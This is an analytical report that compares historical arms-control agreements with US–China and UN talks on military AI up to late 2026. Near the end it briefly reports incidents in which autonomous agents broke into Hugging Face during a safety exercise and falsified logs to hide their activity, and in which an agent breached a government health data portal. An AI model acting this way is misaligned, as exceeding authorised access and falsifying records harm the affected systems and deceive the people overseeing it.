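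Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer who took part in the 1998 negotiations, blames conflicting interests. The Soviet Union and the United States both sent fleets around the world, so both wanted free passage. China objects to military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, where it controls fishing and other resources, while the United States considers this surveillance lawful. Navies that both want to be in the same waters can agree on how to pass each other safely, but a navy that wants the other to leave may not prioritize safe encounters. Winkler quotes an American admiral, Samuel Paparo, who thinks Beijing deliberately creates "tense, uncomfortable situations", hoping American forces will leave. Paparo commands forces on one side of the dispute, however, and China sees the surveillance itself as the provocation.

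The 1998 agreement also had design weaknesses. Between 2005 and 2009, according to Pedrozo, most of the harassment came from ships and aircraft of China's fisheries and ocean agencies, and later from fishing boats and cargo ships. The agreement was between armed forces, so it did not cover any of these. Winkler adds that it binds only the two defence ministries, whereas the 1972 agreement bound two governments, and that both sides now publicise bad behaviour instead of discussing it in private.

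Confrontations between American and Chinese forces continued after the rules improved. In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks, and China reaffirmed a regional code that contained the missing signals. The ministries added rules for encounters in the air in 2015, but in 2023 a Chinese fighter still flew close to an American bomber. This suggests that the conflict over surveillance matters more than how the rules are written. The rules may still have helped, because nobody knows how many encounters would have gone badly without them.

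The yearly talks have also been easier to interrupt. China suspended them, along with other military dialogues, in August 2022. The two sides next met in person in April 2024, when 18 Chinese officials and 18 Americans gathered in Honolulu (CNN, 2024). They have since met twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, reports that they met in November 2026, in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and reviewed how they had carried out the rules of behaviour. The underlying dispute remains unresolved. After the previous round, in May, the Chinese military repeated its objection to "close-in reconnaissance", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026).

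A safety rule that places no burden on ships at sea can still have political drawbacks. Pedrozo opposes a full Incidents at Sea agreement with China because he fears that China would use the negotiations to demand limits on American surveillance, and that signing would raise the Chinese navy's standing.

### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s armies were nearly able to field lasers that permanently blind soldiers. A Chinese company was already advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, added a protocol against blinding lasers.

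The ban on blinding lasers covers only those specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if that is just one of their purposes in combat. Armies can keep lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily. A dazzler can stop a driver at a checkpoint or spoil a gunner's aim, so an army loses little by giving up lasers that blind permanently. Scharre and Lamberth credit the ban's success partly to this. They also note that it is hard to explain why international law forbids blinding an enemy soldier but allows killing him.

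States gave up little by banning the weapon because it had little military value. But many weapons have little value, and states have not written treaties against most of them. They seem to have banned this one because permanent blindness horrified people. Norms and interests therefore both mattered, but the ban is weak evidence that a norm can restrain states when they have more to lose by complying.

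The protocol has no inspectors, and inspectors would struggle to verify compliance because it defines the weapon by its designer's intention. A powerful dazzler can also cause permanent eye damage at short range. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. China denied it. Even if the complaint was accurate, it did not show that the lasers were designed to blind people permanently.

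Scharre and Lamberth report that no armed force has fielded blinding lasers, though many could build them. This is encouraging, but a secret stockpile would leave no trace until someone used it. Widespread use would be hard to hide, since army doctors would see many soldiers with the same injury. Detecting cheating only after the first attacks may be enough for a weapon that would not decide a war, because rivals would still have time to respond.

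### Submarine warfare

The submarine rules required far more restraint, and they failed. Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to stop the vessel, search it for forbidden cargo and get the crew to safety. A cruiser could do this, but a submarine relied on surprise, was easy to sink once it surfaced, and had no room for another ship's crew.

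German submarines mostly followed the rules early in the First World War. Britain had already begun arming its merchant ships. The government assured Parliament that the guns were only for defence against other armed merchant ships, but it instructed captains to fire on any submarine clearly pursuing them with hostile intent. In February 1915 Germany responded to a British blockade by announcing that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. In May a German submarine sank the passenger liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. American protests brought a partial pause, but Germany resumed unrestricted attacks in early 1917, and the United States entered the war that April.

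Governments therefore knew what the problem was when they met after the war. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, which also produced the limits on battleships, Britain proposed banning submarines. France and others replied that the fault lay in how navies used them. The London treaty of 1930 only repeated that submarines had to warn merchant ships and protect their crews, as did a protocol of 1936 that Germany also accepted.

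On the day Britain declared war in September 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the submarine rules. Within weeks, Germany allowed them to attack without warning ships that sailed without lights near Britain or used their radios when stopped. A radio call could bring a British warship within hours, so even an unarmed merchant ship was a threat to a submarine on the surface. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. At the Nuremberg trials, the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but they did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and American navies had done similar things.

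The gain from breaking the submarine rules (T in the earlier illustration) was zero in peacetime, when nobody was sinking merchant ships, but enormous in a war between countries that depended on imports. The interest-based claim therefore explains why the rules collapsed. It explains less well why governments accepted them, because they were agreeing to give up the main advantage of submarines in war, even though this seemed a small concession in peacetime.

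Better verification would not have saved the rules, because both sides soon knew when a ship had been sunk. The problem was that a submarine captain looking through a periscope often could not tell an armed merchant ship from an unarmed one, and he might lose his boat if he surfaced to find out. Even a captain who wanted to follow the rules could not do so safely, and every violation gave the other side a reason for its own. The political scientist James Morrow, whose work Lamberth and Scharre cite, found the same pattern in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and he concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

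Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have worked better, as the ban on poison gas did in the same war. But gas was less useful than submarines, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clarity of a complete ban mattered. The Treaty of Versailles did prohibit Germany from having any submarines, and Germany secretly continued its design work abroad until it could build them openly in 1935. The victors had imposed that ban, so it is weak evidence of how Germany would have treated one it accepted freely.

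### Anti-personnel mines

The first modern rules on land mines also let armies use them under certain conditions. The 1980 convention required armies to keep mines away from civilians or to mark the minefields. Many armies ignored these requirements, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s, there were by one estimate more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and mines had killed thousands of civilians.

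In 1991 two charities, one of American veterans and one German, began a joint campaign for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. When the convention's members discussed mines in 1995, only 14 governments supported a ban, and the convention could act only by consensus. The campaigners and sympathetic governments therefore left the convention. Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996 and challenged the other governments there to return within a year to sign a treaty. In 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning the production, stockpiling, transfer and use of these mines. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have often cited this process.

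The United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty. Its supporters hoped that a total ban would make the mines shameful even for countries that had not joined. Scharre and Lamberth point out that some definitions in the seemingly simple text are complicated. The drafters put the exceptions there to keep the main message simple. For example, the treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, even if they have a device that kills anyone who tampers with them.

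By 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The stigma against mines also affected the United States, which is not a member. In 2014 it promised not to use anti-personnel mines except on the Korean Peninsula, a decision that is hard to explain by military interest alone. But the promise was limited, because it exempted the place where the United States most expected to need the mines. In November 2024, when Ukraine was losing ground, the United States agreed to supply it with anti-personnel mines.

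#### The withdrawals

Russia used these mines widely after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Scharre and Lamberth report that Human Rights Watch had identified at least seven types in four Ukrainian regions by that June. Five of Russia's neighbours then left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five gave the required six months' notice. A member at war cannot leave until the war ends, so Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

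Scharre and Lamberth thought in 2022 that something like this might happen. They suggested that many governments joined after the Cold War because they did not expect to use the weapons they were giving up. When Russia became a serious threat, keeping that promise meant going without weapons they might need. This fits the interest-based claim closely, and the timing is unusually clear because the members' needs changed while the treaty's text did not.

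Finland and Norway fit this pattern less well. Finland has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and had long relied on mines for its defence, but it joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. Military need alone would have kept it out, so its reputation among other European governments probably mattered. Norway also borders Russia, but it decided in 2025 to stay in the treaty to preserve the stigma against mines. Its border with Russia is short, so staying was a smaller military sacrifice than it would have been for Finland.

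The five countries left because the country they feared had never joined the treaty. Verification had almost nothing to do with it. The treaty relies on members' own reports about their stockpiles, and none of the five left because it suspected another member of cheating. A ban that omits the main military powers can work for as long as its members don't expect to fight one of them. More than 155 countries remain in the treaty, and most of them still don't expect to fight one of those powers.

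### Conventional forces in Europe

Of the five agreements, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe relied most on inspection. During the Cold War, NATO feared that the Soviet Union and its allies could use their much larger tank forces for a surprise attack. The two alliances discussed cuts throughout the 1970s and 1980s without agreeing on any. New talks began in 1989, and 22 countries signed the treaty in November 1990.

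The treaty gave each alliance the same limits between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. These are large objects that inspectors can count. Every year, countries exchanged detailed figures on what they had and where they kept it, and they had to accept inspections at short notice. Inspectors watched crews cut up or convert the surplus. By the end of 1995 the members had disposed of more than 50,000 pieces of equipment.

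Governments gave up a great deal of equipment under the treaty, but they could no longer use or pay for much of it. Most of the cuts fell on the Soviet side, so the treaty looks like the kind of deep limit that Downs and colleagues would expect to need strong enforcement. But some of the sacrifice came before the treaty, since Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that he would withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe whatever NATO did. Before the signing, the Soviet army also moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. By the time the treaty took effect in 1992, the Soviet Union and its alliance had both ceased to exist, and Russia could not have afforded the old force.

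Inspection was still useful because it let countries that had been enemies a few years earlier confirm that the surplus was gone and know roughly what their neighbours had. Satellites alone would have done this poorly, because tanks can be hidden in sheds and moved by rail. The inspections were also less threatening than they would have been ten years earlier, since nobody expected an attack.

Inspectors could expose a problem but could not make Russia accept the limits. The treaty capped the equipment Russia could keep near its northern and southern borders, and by the mid-1990s Russia wanted more there because of its war in Chechnya. Russia openly exceeded the cap, and in 1996 the members relaxed it. In 1999 they signed a revised treaty that limited each country instead of the two alliances. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and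 Russia objected to being bound while NATO expanded towards it.

Russia suspended its participation in 2007. Scharre and Lamberth think this was probably a response to American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe, but the refusal to ratify gave Russia another grievance. Russia stopped attending the treaty's meetings in 2015 and formally withdrew in November 2023. NATO members then suspended the treaty.

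Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse to the change from two great powers to several. That explanation fits the ABM Treaty better than this one, because the dispute over European forces was still mainly between Russia and NATO. But Russia no longer wanted a balance that limited its own forces while its former allies joined NATO, and by 2007 it was able to refuse.

Russia's neighbours could still follow its military build-up after they lost the inspections. In late 2021 commercial satellites photographed Russian forces gathering near Ukraine, and the United States warned publicly of an invasion. Inspectors might have provided more detail, but by then the main uncertainty was whether Russia would attack, which they could not have determined by counting tanks.

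## What have governments agreed about military AI?

By the end of November 2026, no treaty limited military AI. Governments had issued statements on human control and several sets of voluntary principles, and had decided to spend two more years drafting rules for autonomous weapons. The United States and China had also set up a dialogue and planned a warning line between them. Each of these steps can be used to test the claim that states accept only limits that require little sacrifice.

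### Geneva, May 2024

According to the Los Angeles Times, the United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and Xi appeared serious about wanting an emergency line. Officials from the two governments then met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese officials treated the danger of AI escaping human control as theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls on chips.

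Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". They had some reason to, because a country that is behind loses more from a freeze than the leader does. The Soviet Union had made the same objection to the missile freeze the United States proposed in 1964.

The two sides also disagreed about where the technology was heading. The leading American companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese companies were mostly using AI in factories and services. If Chinese officials did not expect AGI soon, limits on it would have solved an American problem and left China worse off. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was ever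 so uninterested in AGI and thinks it fell behind because it lacked computing power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, described an American suspicion that China's focus on applications might conceal "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere".

Chinese officials had other worries about military AI. In a 2021 position paper, quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), China warned of "strategic miscalculation" and damage to the global strategic balance. So the Geneva talks probably stalled over which danger to discuss and over chips, and better inspection technology would not have prevented that.

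### Human control over nuclear weapons

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and reached a one-sentence agreement on AI. According to the White House account, which Lonergan quotes, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal".

The sentence covers only the decision to use a weapon, which is narrower than some descriptions suggest. The Los Angeles Times, for example, describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. A president could still make the decision personally after AI had interpreted the radar data, estimated how much time was left and ranked the options. In early 2023 the United States had proposed broader wording, under which people would also stay involved in every action critical to informing the decision. Biden and Xi did not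 go that far. They also did not define human control or offer each other any way to check it.

Neither government seems to have given anything up. The United States had already adopted the broader policy for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. China's leaders keep tight political control of their armed forces, and Lonergan notes that they judge the security risks of AI partly by the threat to the party's rule. They have little reason to let software start a nuclear war. A government that secretly automated the decision to use nuclear weapons would endanger itself before anyone else, so the promise is close to self-enforcing.

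That could change, because a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want retaliation to be at least partly automatic. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, although it left the last step to officers in a bunker. If Chinese or American leaders came to fear such an attack, they would find the promise harder to keep, and if they broke it, the other side would probably not see it.

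### A dialogue and a warning line, 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that U.S. and Chinese officials saw as a powerful tool for breaking into computer systems. In May, after Trump's state visit to China, South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue.

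The officials who met in New York that September were economic negotiators, led by Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The arrangement gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but the same people also argue about tariffs and chips, so either side can easily delay progress on one subject to gain something on another. It also leaves out the defence ministries, which would have to carry out any promise about weapons.

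Xi and Trump endorsed the plan in Washington on 25 September, and their governments published separate accounts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange would take place by November, and the two countries would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

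Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), which reports the Chinese release, lists almost the same commitments as the White House but refers to "AI". The White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's account of the meeting added that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Neither government's commitment on AI mentioned weapons. The two armed forces separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

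The governments did not define an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP interviewed for *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the line. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions about which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. A person involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

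Lonergan treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which seems right. She does not count them as arms control because they do not restrain either country's AI, change the balance of power, or include verification or enforcement. Each government would like to hear early about the other's accidents, but reporting its own could expose a weakness. Neither accepts that burden until the two sides agree on what they must report.

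In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). These exchanges would also impose no restrictions, but they could show each side what the other considers adequate testing.

United Daily News (2026), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported on 21 November that China and the United States had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Three days later, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the round as scheduled and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place.

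### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he described in three ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

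The three versions would have different effects. The examples below apply each version to three cases. Here, "involved" in the first version means that a person approves each attack.

| Bessent's wording | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself | A drone that searches for vehicles for an hour and attacks those it finds | A bombing campaign that a general orders from a target list drawn up by AI |
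|---|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No autonomy in "major military actions" | Allowed | Depends on the number of drones and the meaning of "major" | Allowed |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human | Allowed | Allowed, if a person sent the drone | Allowed |

The first version would be a real sacrifice, because both navies already have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles when a crew may have only seconds to react. The third would change very little, since a person orders almost any large operation today. All three permit the bombing campaign, in which AI may have shaped the decision more than the general did. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, worries that commanders under pressure may come to depend on AI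 recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He adds that China's armed forces want AI partly to help them decide faster than their opponents.

The Chinese account does not mention military action. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Rediff (2026) prints similar wording from Xinhua alongside Bessent's account. The two accounts don't contradict each other. Xi's statement covers all AI, civilian and military, but it is his view of what the countries should do and does not specify which weapons are permitted.

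No joint text can settle the difference, because VOA reports that the agreement on military AI appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Washington had not yet published its own account of the meeting when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The public evidence for it therefore consists largely of one official's television interview.

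Neither government offered any verification. It is difficult to confirm human approval even for a single drone that an inspector is allowed to open, and it would be harder for a headquarters planning a war.

If Bessent's narrower versions are right, neither country gave up anything it wanted. His broadest version goes further than existing American policy. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each attack. Neither government announced plans to cancel or redesign a weapon. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and three days before the meeting his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

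The agreement could still matter if military planners on either side treat it as an instruction. A general who proposes an autonomous first strike would at least have to explain why it doesn't contradict the president. But neither government could see this effect inside the other, so neither would have much reason to rely on it.

### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

The slower talks on autonomous weapon systems take place among the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which states added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. The members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block any proposal. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, and in 2023 they asked a group of government experts to work out what an "instrument" might contain. The term covers anything from a treaty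 to a set of guidelines, and the members did not decide whether this one would be binding.

The experts agreed on a set of elements in September 2026. Under their earlier drafts, states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war. They would regulate the rest, for example by limiting the types of target or how long and over what area a weapon may operate.

A ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully would require states to give up little, because the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. It would be useful mainly because states would have to agree on which weapons it covers. Limits on targets, time and area could restrict weapons that armies want, so a government's response to those limits is a better test of how much it will accept.

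Since 2018 China has supported banning some autonomous weapons, but it has defined them narrowly, as lethal systems that run without any human intervention, that nobody can switch off once they start, that kill indiscriminately and that evolve by themselves beyond what people expect. Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban and continue with nearly everything it was developing.

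#### The vote and the conference

In October 2026, 163 states, about 84 per cent of the UN's members, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The vote took place in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a government that votes for talks gives up nothing yet. The total also doesn't show how many of the 163 were developing autonomous weapons. A vote from a country that was developing them would be much better evidence against the interest-based claim than a vote from a country with no such programme.

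The convention's members met in Geneva the following month for their seventh review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, they ended the conference on 21 November with a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. The expert group will draft it and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

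The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most of the members wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Both governments have previously argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference president said that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "elaborate". Governments that agree to negotiate accept that the result may be a commitment, while those that elaborate a text can still decide at the end that it is only guidance.

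Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's outcome a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". She regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the others.

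Campaigners criticized the decision more bluntly. The coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, pointed out that armies were already using autonomous technology on the battlefield. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the conference had failed to establish the steps needed to adopt new rules.

The result closely fits the interest-based claim. Two of the states with the most to lose from a treaty accepted a process that commits them to further meetings but lets them block its outcome. They could have prevented the process itself, but perhaps they preferred to keep the subject in a forum where they have a veto.

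Supporters of a treaty could take it elsewhere, as the campaign against land mines did in 1996, or to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Governments negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons that way, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could have strict rules and many members, but it would probably not bind the states whose weapons worry its supporters most.

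### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

Some governments have tried voluntary principles instead. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action.

At the same summit the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late 2024 almost 60 countries had endorsed a revised version, but China and Russia had not. Governments that endorse the declaration promise to review new weapons for legality, give AI systems clearly defined uses, test them throughout their working lives and train the people who operate them. They also promise to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the declaration provides for no inspectors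 or penalties.

The United States had already adopted most of these practices for its own forces, and any competent army wants weapons that work as intended. The declaration may have meant more change for smaller countries that had no procedure for reviewing new weapons. The early version also contained the broader wording on nuclear weapons, its only passage about a specific and dangerous use, but the United States dropped it before other governments signed up in November 2023.

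That wording returned at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 governments, but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that called for keeping people involved in both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Two months later in Peru, Xi accepted the shorter sentence, which covered only the decision. The setting and the other party were also different, but the sequence suggests that China was willing to promise human control over the decision itself and less willing to promise it over the steps leading up to it.

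At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. They included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The 35 countries affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command, testing, training and, as far as security allowed, some exchange of information on national oversight.

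Ukraine's endorsement suggests that the principles were not very demanding. It was fighting for survival with drones that increasingly relied on AI, and was unlikely to accept a text that took useful weapons away from its soldiers. The American refusal is harder to interpret. The United States had supported the two earlier texts, and the one in Spain would have added little to what the Pentagon was already doing. The Trump administration's dislike of international rules and its strained relations with Europe probably mattered more than any particular weapon. A government can therefore refuse a limit that would require it to give up almost nothing, which is consistent with the claim that states accept only undemanding limits.

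### Can vague commitments harden?

Governments have given up very little so far in these agreements. Defenders of the agreements say they are early steps, and that vague promises can become stricter once officials have met, agreed on terms and learned what the other side will tolerate.

The nuclear sentence of 2024 supports them to some extent. It followed years of Track Two talks, which are private meetings between former officials and experts from both countries. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part, told NPR, in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on that subject. Sarah Beran, a former White House official, used the same kind of meeting to suggest ways of restoring military talks after China cut them off in 2022. The two governments then negotiated over those ideas officially, and Biden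 and Xi agreed in 2023 to resume the talks. Shanahan also says Chinese participants have become more willing to discuss AI, even where they think China is behind. These accounts come from people who believe in such meetings, but the official agreements they describe did follow.

A better documented example comes from Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments agreed to voluntarily announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice period to six weeks and accepted inspections they had no right to refuse. A treaty limiting tanks and artillery followed in 1990. Much of the speed was due to Gorbachev coming to power, and without him the rules might have stayed as they were, but his negotiators could tighten an existing rule instead of having to create one.

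The talks on autonomous weapons have also progressed steadily, from principles in 2019 to a request for elements in 2023 and a mandate to draft an instrument in 2026. At three or four years a step, a binding treaty might not take effect until the 2030s. By then, armies will have built and used several more generations of these weapons, and armed forces are usually less willing to give up a weapon they depend on.

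Commitments can also weaken. The United States and China both supported the first REAIM summit, but neither supported the third. Efforts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention failed after years of negotiation. Some past deals with China have made Americans more wary of new ones. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington now believes earlier agreements, including the one on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, put American companies at a disadvantage. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in Track Two meetings, thinks the meetings can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot replace government leadership.

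The Helsinki rule contained numbers, which most of the AI statements lack. Other governments could therefore see whether a state had given notice, and could later argue for a lower threshold or a longer warning. A promise to keep AI "under human control" has no numbers to tighten, and governments could repeat it for twenty years without restricting anything. The planned US-China incident channel is vague at present, but negotiators know how to fill its gaps. They could agree on a list of events, a deadline in hours and the name of an office that must answer. The commentary from 玉渊谭天 adds that without notifications the two governments will have no record of cases, and so cannot learn how the risks develop.

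Even people who favour more talks don't expect them to lead quickly to limits on weapons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve discussions with China. But Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

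## Which measures would serve rivals' own interests?

Two governments that refuse to limit their military AI may still want to avoid an unintended war. They could agree on warnings, rules for close encounters and other risk-reduction measures without inspecting each other's software. But without inspections, a measure lasts only if both sides want to keep it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington research institute, similarly argues that US-China measures on AI require mutual self-interest rather than trust.

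Four tests follow from the earlier cases:

- Each side gains from keeping the measure.
- Cheating brings little.
- Compliance shows in ordinary conduct, so a rival can see it without special access.
- The measure discloses little secret information.

Few measures pass all four, but poor visibility matters less when cheating brings little.

| Measure | Do both gain? | Does cheating bring little? | Is compliance visible? | Does it protect secrets? |
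|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes | Not if the incident is hard to trace | Only if the rival finds the incident itself | Depends on what a notice contains |
| Human control over nuclear launch | Yes | Yes, in peacetime | No | Yes |
| Encounter rules and markings for unmanned craft | Yes, if both accept the other's presence | Yes for the rules, less so for markings | Yes for conduct, no for the truth of a marking | Mostly |
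| Exchange of testing practice | Yes, modestly | Mostly | No | Only if results stay private |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Yes | No, because open release can win customers | Yes for open releases, no for thefts | Mostly |

*Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli, 2024) explains why governments might start with informal measures like these. Péczeli uses "arms control" to include risk reduction, and treats it as part of the competition between great powers, which have often used agreements to preserve an advantage. She would therefore let rivals keep developing AI and restrain only its most destabilising uses. She thinks the easiest agreements cover things states have already decided not to do. Informal commitments are quick to negotiate and easy to adapt to new technology, but also easy to drop. Lonergan gives the example of Russia, which in 2023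 stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this kind.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an early list of measures for AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They suggested rules for encounters between autonomous craft, markings to identify them, areas off limits to them, more openness about testing, and strict human control over nuclear launch. They worried mainly about accidents with unreliable systems. *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), also published by the think tank CNAS, repeated the call after the Chinese balloon incident and warned that people may trust machines too much.

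### An incident channel

An incident channel would let each government warn the other early about a serious AI accident or attack. Both would benefit if a warning kept an accident from being mistaken for an attack. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) calls for regular contact to begin before a crisis.

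The closest precedent is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. According to Lonergan, the two governments extended the centres' role to cyber crises in 2013, and President Obama used the link on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The government that felt attacked sent that message, so a channel for AI would have to handle complaints and questions as well as admissions.

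#### What would trigger a warning?

Events in 2026 provide some test cases. VOA cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

In a third case, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, according to an analysis in The National Interest summarised by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials discovered the mistake. Al Bayan dates this to 26 September, but Lonergan places what seems to be the same event in the spring, so the details are uncertain.

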